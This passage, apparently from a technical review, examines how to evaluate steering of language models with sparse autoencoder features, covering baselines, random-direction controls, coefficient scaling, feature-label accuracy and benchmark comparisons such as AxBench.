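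Casper had expected this and, two weeks earlier, had listed ten things the paper might do, with a probability for each. The list appears on the Manifold prediction-market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Casper gave 95% to edits with hand-picked features and 5% to edits chosen without looking at the features, such as a random sample from an existing paper on model editing. By Casper's count, the three most likely things happened and the other seven, at 5% to 25% each, did not.

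Casper scored the paper at −0.74 and said it had underperformed. The score is the number of things that happened, 3, minus the number expected from Casper's probabilities, 3.74. The shortfall is small: if the seven unlikely items were independent, Casper's own probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none of them would happen. Casper's criticism of what was missing is stronger.

A reader, Zack Davis, asked whether the steering examples counted as a practical task. Casper replied that they lacked a baseline and a set of edits fixed in advance. Casper conceded that a good baseline is hard to design, because an SAE takes a lot of computing power before the first edit.

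Other commenters disagreed about how much this matters. Chris Leong argued that it matters whether the method works on large models at all, and that outside researchers can run robustness tests but not the scaling experiment. Aaron Scher agreed with Casper about the missing comparisons and suggested checking whether clamping the sycophancy features changes a model's score on sycophancy benchmarks. Templeton and colleagues partly address the criticism in the paper. They write that they wanted to establish that features have the expected effects, not to steer as well as possible, and that they had not rigorously compared their features with other steering methods. This is a reasonable defence of the causal claim, but it leaves open whether the features are useful.

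### What a fair comparison needs

Outside researchers can't rerun the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet because its weights are private, so a fair comparison has to use an open model. The researchers should choose the concepts before anyone searches the feature dictionary, and they should test every method on the same concepts.

Researchers also need to fix the rule for choosing features beforehand, for example "take the feature most active on these ten sentences". If they try five features and keep the one that steers best, they should give the rival method five tries too. They should also choose the steering coefficient on one set of prompts and test it on another. Louapre split about 800 instructions in half to do this. Random directions and a full range of coefficients are further controls.

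The most informative comparison is with a simple direction for the same concept, computed as the average activation on many texts about the concept minus the average on other texts. It would be applied at the same layer with its own tuned coefficient. Louapre compared steering with giving the model an instruction, but not with using such a direction, so the Eiffel Tower experiment can't show whether the SAE found a better direction than subtraction would have.

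A success rate for steering has to count failures, including concepts for which the dictionary has no feature. Suppose a dictionary has features for six of ten concepts and five of them steer well. The success rate is 83% if researchers count only the features they found, and 50% if they count all ten concepts. The gap could easily be that large, given that features were found for only 60% of London boroughs. Steering also fails on individual prompts. Louapre found that about 20% of answers scored zero on mentioning the tower, following the instruction, or fluency.

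The resources each method needs are harder to compare. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained once and yields millions of features, and finding one of them usually takes only a prompt or two, whereas a simple direction may need a new set of examples for every concept. For a single landmark, the simple direction needs far fewer resources. Over thousands of concepts, the SAE might need fewer, so researchers should report the resources used for training and for each concept separately.

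## What controls does a steering experiment need?

When steering changes a model's output, the chosen direction may have carried the concept, or any intervention of that size may have disturbed the model enough to cause the change. Researchers run controls to tell these explanations apart, and the controls they need depend partly on how they steer the model.

### Adding a direction or clamping a feature

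Additive steering adds the same vector αd at every token, where α is the steering coefficient and d is the feature's decoder direction. Clamping, the method used in the Golden Gate demonstration, adds whatever multiple of d brings the feature to a fixed value. Suppose α and the fixed value are both 5. On a token where the feature is inactive, both methods add 5d. On a token where the feature already has the value 8, additive steering still adds 5d, but clamping subtracts 3d. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, chose additive steering to avoid such reversals.

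*AxBench* (2025) tested additive steering and clamping on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. On its 0-to-2 scale, which Louapre adopted, additive steering averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088. Cases where clamping lowers a feature can't explain much of the gap, because a version that only raises features scored 0.090. Louapre found the opposite with the Eiffel Tower feature on Llama, so neither method is better in general.

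Clamping also works with a direction that doesn't come from an SAE. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives a version that first removes whatever the activation already contains along the direction:

x′ = x + αd − (u · x)u

where u is d scaled to length 1.

### Scaling the coefficient to the activation

A steering coefficient means little unless the reader knows how long the activations are. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) scale every decoder direction to length 1 and choose the range of coefficients from the average activation length at the steered layer. That average was about 1,577 for Qwen3 1.7B, 772 for Gemma 2 2B and 35 for Llama 3.1 8B, so they mostly used coefficients of up to 1,000, 400 and 10, respectively. A coefficient of 10 adds a vector 29% as long as the average activation in Llama, but less than 1% as long in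 Qwen.

The average activation length is only a rough guide, because lengths vary within a text. In Qwen, the average was 1,577 over the prompts but about 840 over the generated text, so a coefficient of 1,000 is 63% of the first figure and 119% of the second. Adding a perpendicular vector 1.19 times as long as the activation increases the activation's length by a factor of √(1 + 1.19²), or about 1.55. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a factor of 1.57. The same calculation with the prompt average gives 1.18.

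Researchers who give the coefficient as a multiple of the feature's maximum, as in the Golden Gate demonstration, should also report the norm of the activations. Coefficients that work at one layer may not work at another. In Gemma 2 2B, Khan and colleagues found that coefficients that worked at layer 22 made the text incoherent at layer 24, where they estimated that the same settings steered the model about 2.5 times as strongly.

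### A range of coefficients, in both directions

Testing a single coefficient can make a working direction look useless. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 1.4 million steered answers generated with three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model judged whether each answer lacked the concept, expressed it successfully, or no longer addressed the prompt coherently. As the coefficient rose, the success rate climbed and then fell. The useful range was wide for some concepts and very narrow for others. Across all coefficients tested, only 11–23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. The directions came from labelled examples, not SAEs.

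Researchers should also steer in the opposite direction. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They built the direction from pairs of contrasting examples and measured its effect on the difference between the logits of two answers. Adding the direction raised this difference by 4.23, and subtracting it lowered the difference by 3.90. A general disturbance would tend to push the difference the same way in both cases. Random directions, which have no preferred sign, raised it by 1.12 on average, so the experiment did contain such an effect.

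### Prompts that should respond differently

If a feature represents a concept, steering with it should leave unrelated tasks mostly intact. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer with philosophy features while the model explains how to make tomato soup or change a tyre.

Prompts on the same subject can be an even better control if the label predicts a different result for each. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three it lowered that score when the user was right. This suggests that the direction made the model disagree with users in general, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

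Steering may also change a model's scores without changing its answers. On 1,024 new fact-checking questions, the steering raised Qwen's score for the right option, but accuracy did not reliably improve in Qwen or in either of two other models.

### Anthropic's 2024 study of social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early experiment with several of these controls. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested every feature on every benchmark, so each feature served as a control for the others. They measured nine kinds of social bias with the BBQ benchmark and political leanings with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge.

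"Evaluating Feature Steering" varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 for 29 features. For all of them, the model's capability held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these factors are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in "Scaling Monosemanticity", the Golden Gate demonstration used a factor of 10, which is outside the range where capability held up.

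Within the range, many of the features' effects matched their labels. Raising the steering factor for a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Steering with a feature for multiple perspectives and balance reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%.

But some of the largest effects were outside the steered feature's own topic. The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9. A "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Someone who had tested the pro-life feature only on abortion would have missed its effect on immigration answers and concluded that the steering worked as intended.

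Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature don't reliably predict its effects. The study covers 29 features out of millions, and the estimates are noisy because they come from ten sampled answers per question. The researchers also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed how the model interpreted it.

### Why random directions are not neutral

A common control replaces the steering vector with a random one of the same length. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and a fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, so with thousands of dimensions the two are almost perpendicular. Luo and colleagues measured a typical cosine of 0.014.

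These random directions still affect the model. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, they produced an average change of 1.12, which is 26.5% of the real direction's effect. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment, strong random pushes reduced the variety of words in Qwen's answers by about a third. A researcher who compares steering only with an unsteered model may therefore credit the feature with effects that almost any push would have.

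Giving two directions the same length doesn't make them equally disruptive. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that the most responsive directions could affect a model's predictions about 70 times as much as the least responsive. Luo and colleagues therefore match directions by how much they change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts. They measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart, and adjust each coefficient until the divergence is about 0.1. For a small push along a direction u of length 1,

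KL ≈ ½ α² uᵀFu

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. If uᵀFu is four times as large for one direction as for another, the first needs only half the coefficient.

Even with this matching, beating random directions is a fairly weak result. Among 960 control directions of several kinds, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real direction had 73% of its effect on average. That average was larger than the effects of 95% of the random directions, so one of these imperfect directions would have passed the same test.

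Random directions also differ from the changes that occur in a working model, where activations vary much more along some directions than others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore proposed controls based on real activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim make such a control by pairing texts at random, subtracting the activations within each pair and averaging 30 of the differences. This direction differs from an ordinary concept direction only in that the pairs have no concept in common.

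A stricter control can resemble the real direction too closely. Luo and colleagues built 320 control directions from the same pairs of examples as the real one, but chose at random which example in each pair to subtract from the other. Four of these controls had a larger effect than the real direction, enough for the real direction to fail the standard they had set in advance. But the randomization had left much of the real direction in some of the controls. All four had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it, and about a quarter of the 320 were above 0.5.

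### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combine several controls in what they call a steering grid. Its columns are coefficients, and its rows are a single feature, several features together, and random directions. Label checks usually steer one feature at one coefficient, which fills only one cell of the grid.

They looked for features that were more active when a model answered open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" than when it gave practical instructions. One such feature in Qwen was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was strongly active on answers where the model said it had no personal thoughts or emotions. They steered with this feature on eight questions about the model's nature and collected 96 answers at each coefficient.

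| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Answers flagged for repetition | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Variety of words, relative to unsteered | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with varied words and no repeated five-word phrase | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

At +500, Qwen often replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative voice, in one answer calling itself "deep in contemplation and introspection". Going by the label, a higher coefficient should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. The label described the feature at its natural strength, and stronger steering produced something else. But most of these answers soon began repeating phrases, so the new voice was fully coherent in only a minority.

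A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. At −200, disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. Given the feature's label, suppressing it should reduce disclaimers, so only the "we" voice is surprising.

Two more Qwen features show why researchers need to read the answers before deciding that an effect has changed form. When the model was steered with a feature for humans creating art, the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rose steadily with the coefficient until it levelled off near 100%. With a feature for metaphysical questions, the share rose slightly and then fell sharply, but 89% of the answers at the highest coefficient were word loops or similar nonsense.

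Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, whose steered answers were nonsense, and missed the disclaimer feature. Most of Qwen's text was already degraded at the steering coefficients that changed its style, so the screen can't show how common such changes are.

### Three features that are harmless one at a time

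The second row of the grid tests features in combination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with the disclaimer feature and two others, for philosophy of mind and for wonder, using a coefficient of −500. Qwen could still write a recipe when steered with any one of them, but with all three it sometimes kept the layout of a recipe and filled it with invented codes, under headings such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

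Steering with three directions at once also moves the activation further than steering with one at the same coefficient. The sum of these three has length 1.91, so a coefficient of −500 moves the activation by about 955. The fair comparison is therefore with a single direction at a coefficient of about −1,000.

| Push of about the same size | Answers with invented codes | Answers flagged for repetition |
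|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 (0%) | 8.3–54.2% |

The 95% confidence intervals are 4.8–18.7% for the three features and 0.1–0.5% for random directions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, all seven answers came from three prompts, and four of the seven came from the soup recipe. Three of the six random-direction cases were false alarms caused by ordinary abbreviations and words in brackets.

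These numbers measure only one kind of damage. The random directions and the other feature sets triggered the repetition check more often than the original three did. So the Qwen comparison shows that the kind of damage depends on the direction, but not that the original three are more damaging overall.

The other two models provide better evidence on that point. On practical prompts in Gemma, amplifying three features together triggered the repetition check in 58% of answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matching size. In Llama, suppressing three features triggered the check in 21% of answers, while random directions triggered it in none of 120. But steering a single Llama feature at matching strength triggered it in 12.5% of answers and reduced variety by the same amount, so the extra harm from combining features in Llama may come mainly from the size of the push.

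Subtracting a fixed amount from a feature is different from ablating it, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go too far when they conclude that the three Qwen features are jointly necessary for writing meaningful content. The philosophy feature's average value was only about 12 higher on the open-ended answers it responds to than on practical ones. Subtracting 500 therefore probably does much more than switch it off, and on a soup recipe the feature may be almost inactive to begin with. Setting all three features to zero would test necessity more directly.

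### Damaged text that automatic checks miss

The repetition check in these tables flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or contains 21 identical characters in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe such checks as standard in steering research. When they amplified the three Qwen features together, the variety of words in answers to practical questions fell to 35% of normal, but the check flagged none of these answers. The model was repeating whole phrases, which none of the three rules detects.

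Another check is to measure how surprising the steered text is under the unsteered model. This can favour the wrong answers, because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a new style. The one feature that the 50-feature screen flagged produced strings of commas and stray words that were only 1.3 times as surprising per token as normal text, while the disclaimer feature's contemplative voice was 6.8 times as surprising.

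Khan and colleagues used both kinds of check to filter their steering data and removed about 24% of the answers at layer 20. Some of the answers they kept may still have been degraded, since their repetition rule caught only runs of more than 15 identical tokens. Counting distinct words and repeated phrases would catch more of these, though nobody has calibrated Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's thresholds for these counts against human ratings. *AxBench* has a language model rate fluency separately, because a steered model can otherwise score well with fragments that mention both the concept and the task.

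### Predicting the result before steering

Running all these controls for thousands of features takes a lot of computation, so several research groups tried in 2026 to predict which features would steer well. Duan measured two side effects, stability and collateral spread, for 300 features in each of four models. A feature is stable if steering with it changes the logits in a similar way in every context. Its collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that also change, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. Duan predicted both from properties known before steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features and which features are usually active with it.

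The rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40–0.59 for stability and 0.38–0.63 for the number of later features that moved. Duan then steered with new features that the method had rated as clean or messy. In GPT-2 small, the clean features did better on both measures. In Pythia 70M, they were more stable but had no less collateral spread. In Llama 3.1 8B, they had about a quarter less collateral spread but were no more stable. In Gemma 2 2B, their spread was only 4% lower. The most useful predictor differed between models, so researchers would have to refit the method for each one. Duan steered weakly, mostly with a coefficient of 1, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral spread shrank at a coefficient of 2.

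Khan and colleagues tried to predict how large a coefficient a feature needs to raise the refusal rate by 10 points. Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. The correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B, and about zero among the Qwen3 8B features that responded at all. The method could not predict the coefficient itself, but given one feature that was easy to steer and one that was hard, it ranked them correctly 61–82% of the time, where chance is 50%.

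Some predictions of steering's effects are more accurate for directions built from labelled examples. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how directly a concept's representation already points towards particular output words. Across 24 families of concepts, scores computed on Gemma correlated at 0.85 and 0.88 with the effects of steering in a Qwen and a Llama model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering tends to work better when activations with and without the concept are clearly separated. Fan and colleagues wait until the steered model has written a few tokens, then predict whether the full answer will be too weakly steered, successful or incoherent. Their predictions scored about 0.7 out of 1 on new concepts.

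The features that are easiest to steer may also be the least selective. In Khan and colleagues' explanation, crowded features need less force because pushing one also pushes its neighbours, some of which also promote refusal. Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 small disturbed more features at later layers. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unclear whether the features their method selects would pass the other controls.

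## Does a feature's label predict what the feature does?

A feature's label often doesn't predict what the feature does. Most labels describe the texts that activate a feature, while the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with the feature's decoder direction. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a LessWrong post, researchers checked the labels of 50 Gemma 2 SAE features by hand and judged that 38% failed. The failed labels were too broad, too narrow or wrong, or described a pattern in the input when the feature was about predicting the output.

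### What a label leaves out

A label written from activating texts depends only on the SAE's encoder, while steering uses the decoder direction dᵢ. *Steering LLMs?* describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator.

For a small steering coefficient α, Duan approximates the change in the logits as

Δlogits ≈ α J(x) dᵢ

where the matrix J(x) describes how sensitive each logit is to small changes in the activation x. J(x) depends on the later layers and on the rest of the text, so the same push can raise one token's logit in one text and a different token's in another.

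### Two features for "green"

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example from their work at Anthropic. They asked a model for the colour of grass, and it answered "green". Two features active on this prompt, A and B, came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the model's MLP layers compute. Both were active on the word "green" and in code about the colour, and both directly promoted green-related tokens, so anyone labelling them would probably call both "green". But inhibiting Feature B changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting Feature A changed nothing.

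To find how Features A and B differ, Goel and colleagues identified the later features that each influences most, accounting for how the features are active together in real text. Feature A mainly influenced features for hexadecimal colour codes such as #6dbe5b. Feature B influenced features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that Feature A would matter when the answer is a colour code. The model normally gave 00FF00 as the hex value of green, but inhibiting Feature A changed its answer to 0000FF, the code for blue. So both features have a causal role, but on different questions.

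When Goel and colleagues asked a language model for the colour of a sapphire, three active features seemed to be about blue. They concluded that one was about colours in general, one was about red, green and blue as a set, and one was about naming the colour blue. The answer changed only when they inhibited the last one.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer. The score is 0 if the right feature is ranked first and 1 if it is ranked last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

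| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and influenced features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, a drop from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right feature from an average position of 2.8 to 2.4. This gain is modest and based on only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Goel and colleagues also chose features that were hard to tell apart, so the near-chance score for activating texts shows that labels can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

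### Input and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduces two scores for distinguishing features that mainly reflect the input from those that mainly affect the output. Both start with the logit lens, which converts a feature's decoder direction into a logit for every token, skipping the later layers. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the feature's token list.

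The input score measures how often the feature is active on the tokens in its own list:

1. Collect 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature.
2. In each sentence, find the token on which the feature is most active.
3. Calculate the share of these tokens that are in the list.

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model write a token from the list:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record the probability of every possible next token.
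2. Run it again with the feature strongly amplified.
3. In each run, find the listed token that the model ranks highest. Call its rank r and its probability p, and let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Calculate (1 − r/V) p for both runs, and subtract the first result from the second.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a rank factor of 0.996. The output score therefore nearly equals the increase in the probability of the feature's best token.

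One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature seems to record the word the model has just read, which later layers use to predict the next one. A feature in layer 22 whose list was about hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate steering, the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

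An input score of 0 means that a feature is most active on words other than the ones it promotes, so the feature can still detect something. For example, a feature that promotes "hair" might be active on words that often come just before "hair", such as "curly".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. Both scores were low in the layers that followed, and in the last third the initial pattern reversed.

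A plot by Arad and colleagues shows that few features scored high on both, but the paper gives no percentage. These features often promoted a word that commonly follows the expected one. Steering with a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses", and steering with a "missions" feature made it write "statement".

Features in the middle layers with low scores may still affect the output by acting through features in later layers, which the logit lens doesn't account for. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, and steering with it had a very strong effect on the model.

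### How much filtering by output score helps

To test whether the output score predicts steering, Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 short openings while they steered it with each feature. They counted how often tokens from the feature's list appeared in the next 20 tokens. They found an average of 0.5–0.6 such tokens per text for all features and 1.1–1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. A threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

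Part of this gain comes from the way it is measured, because the output score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens. *AxBench* is a more independent test because a language model rates how well the steered text expresses a concept. On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

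These are gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the SAE scores published in *AxBench*, which were lower than those from their own run without filtering. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, so they overstate how well the method would work for someone who needs a particular concept.

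Selecting features without any intervention can be very misleading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined features with large coefficients on a score used to find task-relevant features. In four sets of results, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect of weak steering. They also had the wrong sign for 21–50% of the task-feature pairs.

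### Labels written from the output

If labels based on activating texts miss a feature's effects, researchers can write labels from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of information for a language model that writes the labels:

- the texts that activate the feature most
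- the tokens at the top and bottom of its logit lens ranking
- the tokens whose logits change most when the feature is clamped to a high value on 32 random passages

Only the last method intervenes on the model. The logit lens needs just one matrix multiplication, but it can't detect effects that depend on later layers.

The words that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes can each show only part of what it does. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the same research, describes a Gemma feature that is most active on words such as "election", "inauguration" and "funeral" and promotes tokens such as "day", "week" and "year". Together, the two lists suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "election year" or "inauguration day", which neither list would show alone.

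Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they steered the model with the feature and with each of two random features separately, collecting 12 short texts per feature. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

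| Source of the label | Gemma 2 2B, input test | Gemma 2 2B, output test | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6% | 49.2% | 30.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit lens | 50.1% | 56.5% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Measured logit changes | 44.7% | 54.9% | 21.4% | 72.0% |
| All three | 66.6% | 64.9% | 36.0% | 71.2% |

These results are for SAE features of the residual stream. On Gemma, labels based on effects (measured changes or the logit lens) did better on the output test and worse on the input test than labels from activating texts, and combining all three sources gave the best result on both. On Llama, labels from activating texts did as well on the output test as labels from measured changes and better than labels from the logit lens, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output advantage of effect-based labels as general. The low input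 scores for Llama may partly reflect features that were inactive on all ten sentences, because their labels count as failures.

The researchers also read two labels for each of 100 Gemma features, one based on activating texts and one based on the logit lens. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the logit lens label was more abstract than the other label or added something to it. The researchers only considered labels that had passed both tests, so the two kinds of label probably disagree more often across all features.

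A label based on effects can still be wrong about what a feature represents. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, consider a feature that makes a model reconsider its reasoning. The feature might detect uncertainty, or it might just make the word "Wait" more likely.

To help distinguish context-dependent features from token-level ones, Lin and colleagues measured how much each earlier token influences a feature's activation and how widely that influence is spread. The spread is 0 bits if only one token matters and 3 bits if eight tokens matter equally. When they compared pairs containing one feature of each type, the context-dependent feature had the higher value in 73–84% of pairs. They then examined features that other researchers had used to block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.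 Most of the effective features responded to position in the text and did not seem to recognize harmful intent.

### Does a feature have the same effect everywhere?

A single label for a feature's effect makes most sense if the effect is similar in every text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They ablate one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and compare the resulting changes in the logits. For feature j in context c, the change is

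Δⱼ(c) = φ(x̂ − fⱼ(x) dⱼ) − φ(x̂)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, fⱼ(x) dⱼ is the feature's contribution to it, and φ runs the remaining layers and returns the logits. Both runs leave out the reconstruction error, so the only difference between them is the feature. At the layer where the ablation happens, the change always points along −dⱼ and only its size varies. If the logit changes point in different directions, later layers must be responsible.

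To measure consistency, Hoang and colleagues average the cosine similarity between logit changes over all pairs of contexts. They count a feature as having one consistent direction if the average is at least 0.80. Suppose ablating a feature lowers only the logit for "France" in two contexts and only the logit for "Japan" in a third. The three cosines are 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.33 and the feature does not meet the threshold.

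They studied three SAEs trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features: a standard ReLU SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, and a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token. They selected two kinds of feature from these SAEs.

Value-like features correspond to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. Hoang and colleagues found them using RAVEL, the test of changing one fact without changing others. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. The researchers found these by looking for features active on at least 90% of the prompts in one of four tasks: copying, looking up labels defined in the prompt, applying made-up rules and translating words. They consider translation a mixed case because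 it also relies on vocabulary the model already knows.

| Effect of ablating a value-like feature | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 5 (0.06%) | 14 (1.2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Variation within a few directions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse or no clear pattern | 85.8% | 61.5% | 69.2% |

The remaining value-like features, under 1% for each SAE, had effects in opposite directions or in a few distinct clusters. The effects of pointer-like features were even less structured. Of 239 such features, counting a feature once for each task, three had effects in one consistent direction and three had effects that varied within a few directions. We would expect this from an operation like copying, since copying "apple" means raising different logits than copying "car".

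The threshold for consistency is strict. If the average cosine between pairs of changes is 0.80, each change has a cosine of about 0.89 (√0.80) with the average direction. A feature well below that could still push the model roughly the same way in most contexts. Duan's stability score also compares each change with the average one, but it has no cutoff.

Hoang and colleagues also discarded only effects that were practically zero. After scaling, a negligible change counts as much as a large one, so some features may look diffuse because their effects are tiny. They ablated features at their natural values but didn't test stronger steering, which can have different effects. Layer 12 comes before the layers where Arad and colleagues found features with high output scores, so consistent directions may be more common in later layers.

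### Inconsistent effects can still be causal

Hoang and colleagues tested whether the pointer-like features matter causally by ablating all those selected for a task at once. They had found nine such features in the TopK SAE for the label-lookup task. None of the nine had one consistent direction, yet ablating them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. When the researchers instead ablated nine random features that were similarly active, accuracy averaged 93.6%. Ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the gap was small for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% without the selected features and 98.3% without the random ones. Because the researchers ablated the features in groups, these results don't show that every feature contributes.

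An inconsistent effect is therefore not evidence against a causal role. A feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one text and "car" in another contributes to both answers, but it is poorly suited to steering the model toward the same output in every text. A feature can also be suitable for monitoring a model but not for steering it, or the reverse. Bal found five cases in which a feature clearly passed a causal test for one of these uses and scored exactly zero for the other, and recommends validating each use separately.

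A feature's effect can vary across prompts and still support its label, if the label predicts how the effect varies. "Apple" would be a bad label for the copying feature. The label "copies the word that followed this phrase earlier" predicts that ablating the feature should lower the logit of whichever word the model is about to copy, which differs from prompt to prompt. If that happens on new prompts, the variation supports the label. If the effects vary in ways the label can't predict, the feature may still be causal, but its label doesn't explain what it does. Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis can't distinguish these cases, because it compares a feature's effects with one another and not with the right answer to each prompt.

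## Does steering with learned features beat simpler methods?

Steering with a single SAE feature usually does worse than simpler methods at making a model write about a chosen concept while still answering the user. On the benchmark most researchers use for this comparison, prompting scored more than five times as high. Better feature selection has since narrowed the gap, but prompting is still ahead. These results don't settle whether features cause what their labels describe, because a feature can have the labelled effect and still be a poor way to control a model.

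### Concepts and training data

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues released *AxBench*, which compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same test. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma 2 9B, at layers 20 and 31. Each of the four combinations of model and layer has its own set of 500 concepts.

The concepts are labels of SAE features from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. Examples include "Biographical information about a person" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Using these labels helps SAEs because there is a feature for every concept. But if a label is wrong, the SAE method steers with the wrong feature, while every other method is unaffected because it learns the concept from the words of the label.

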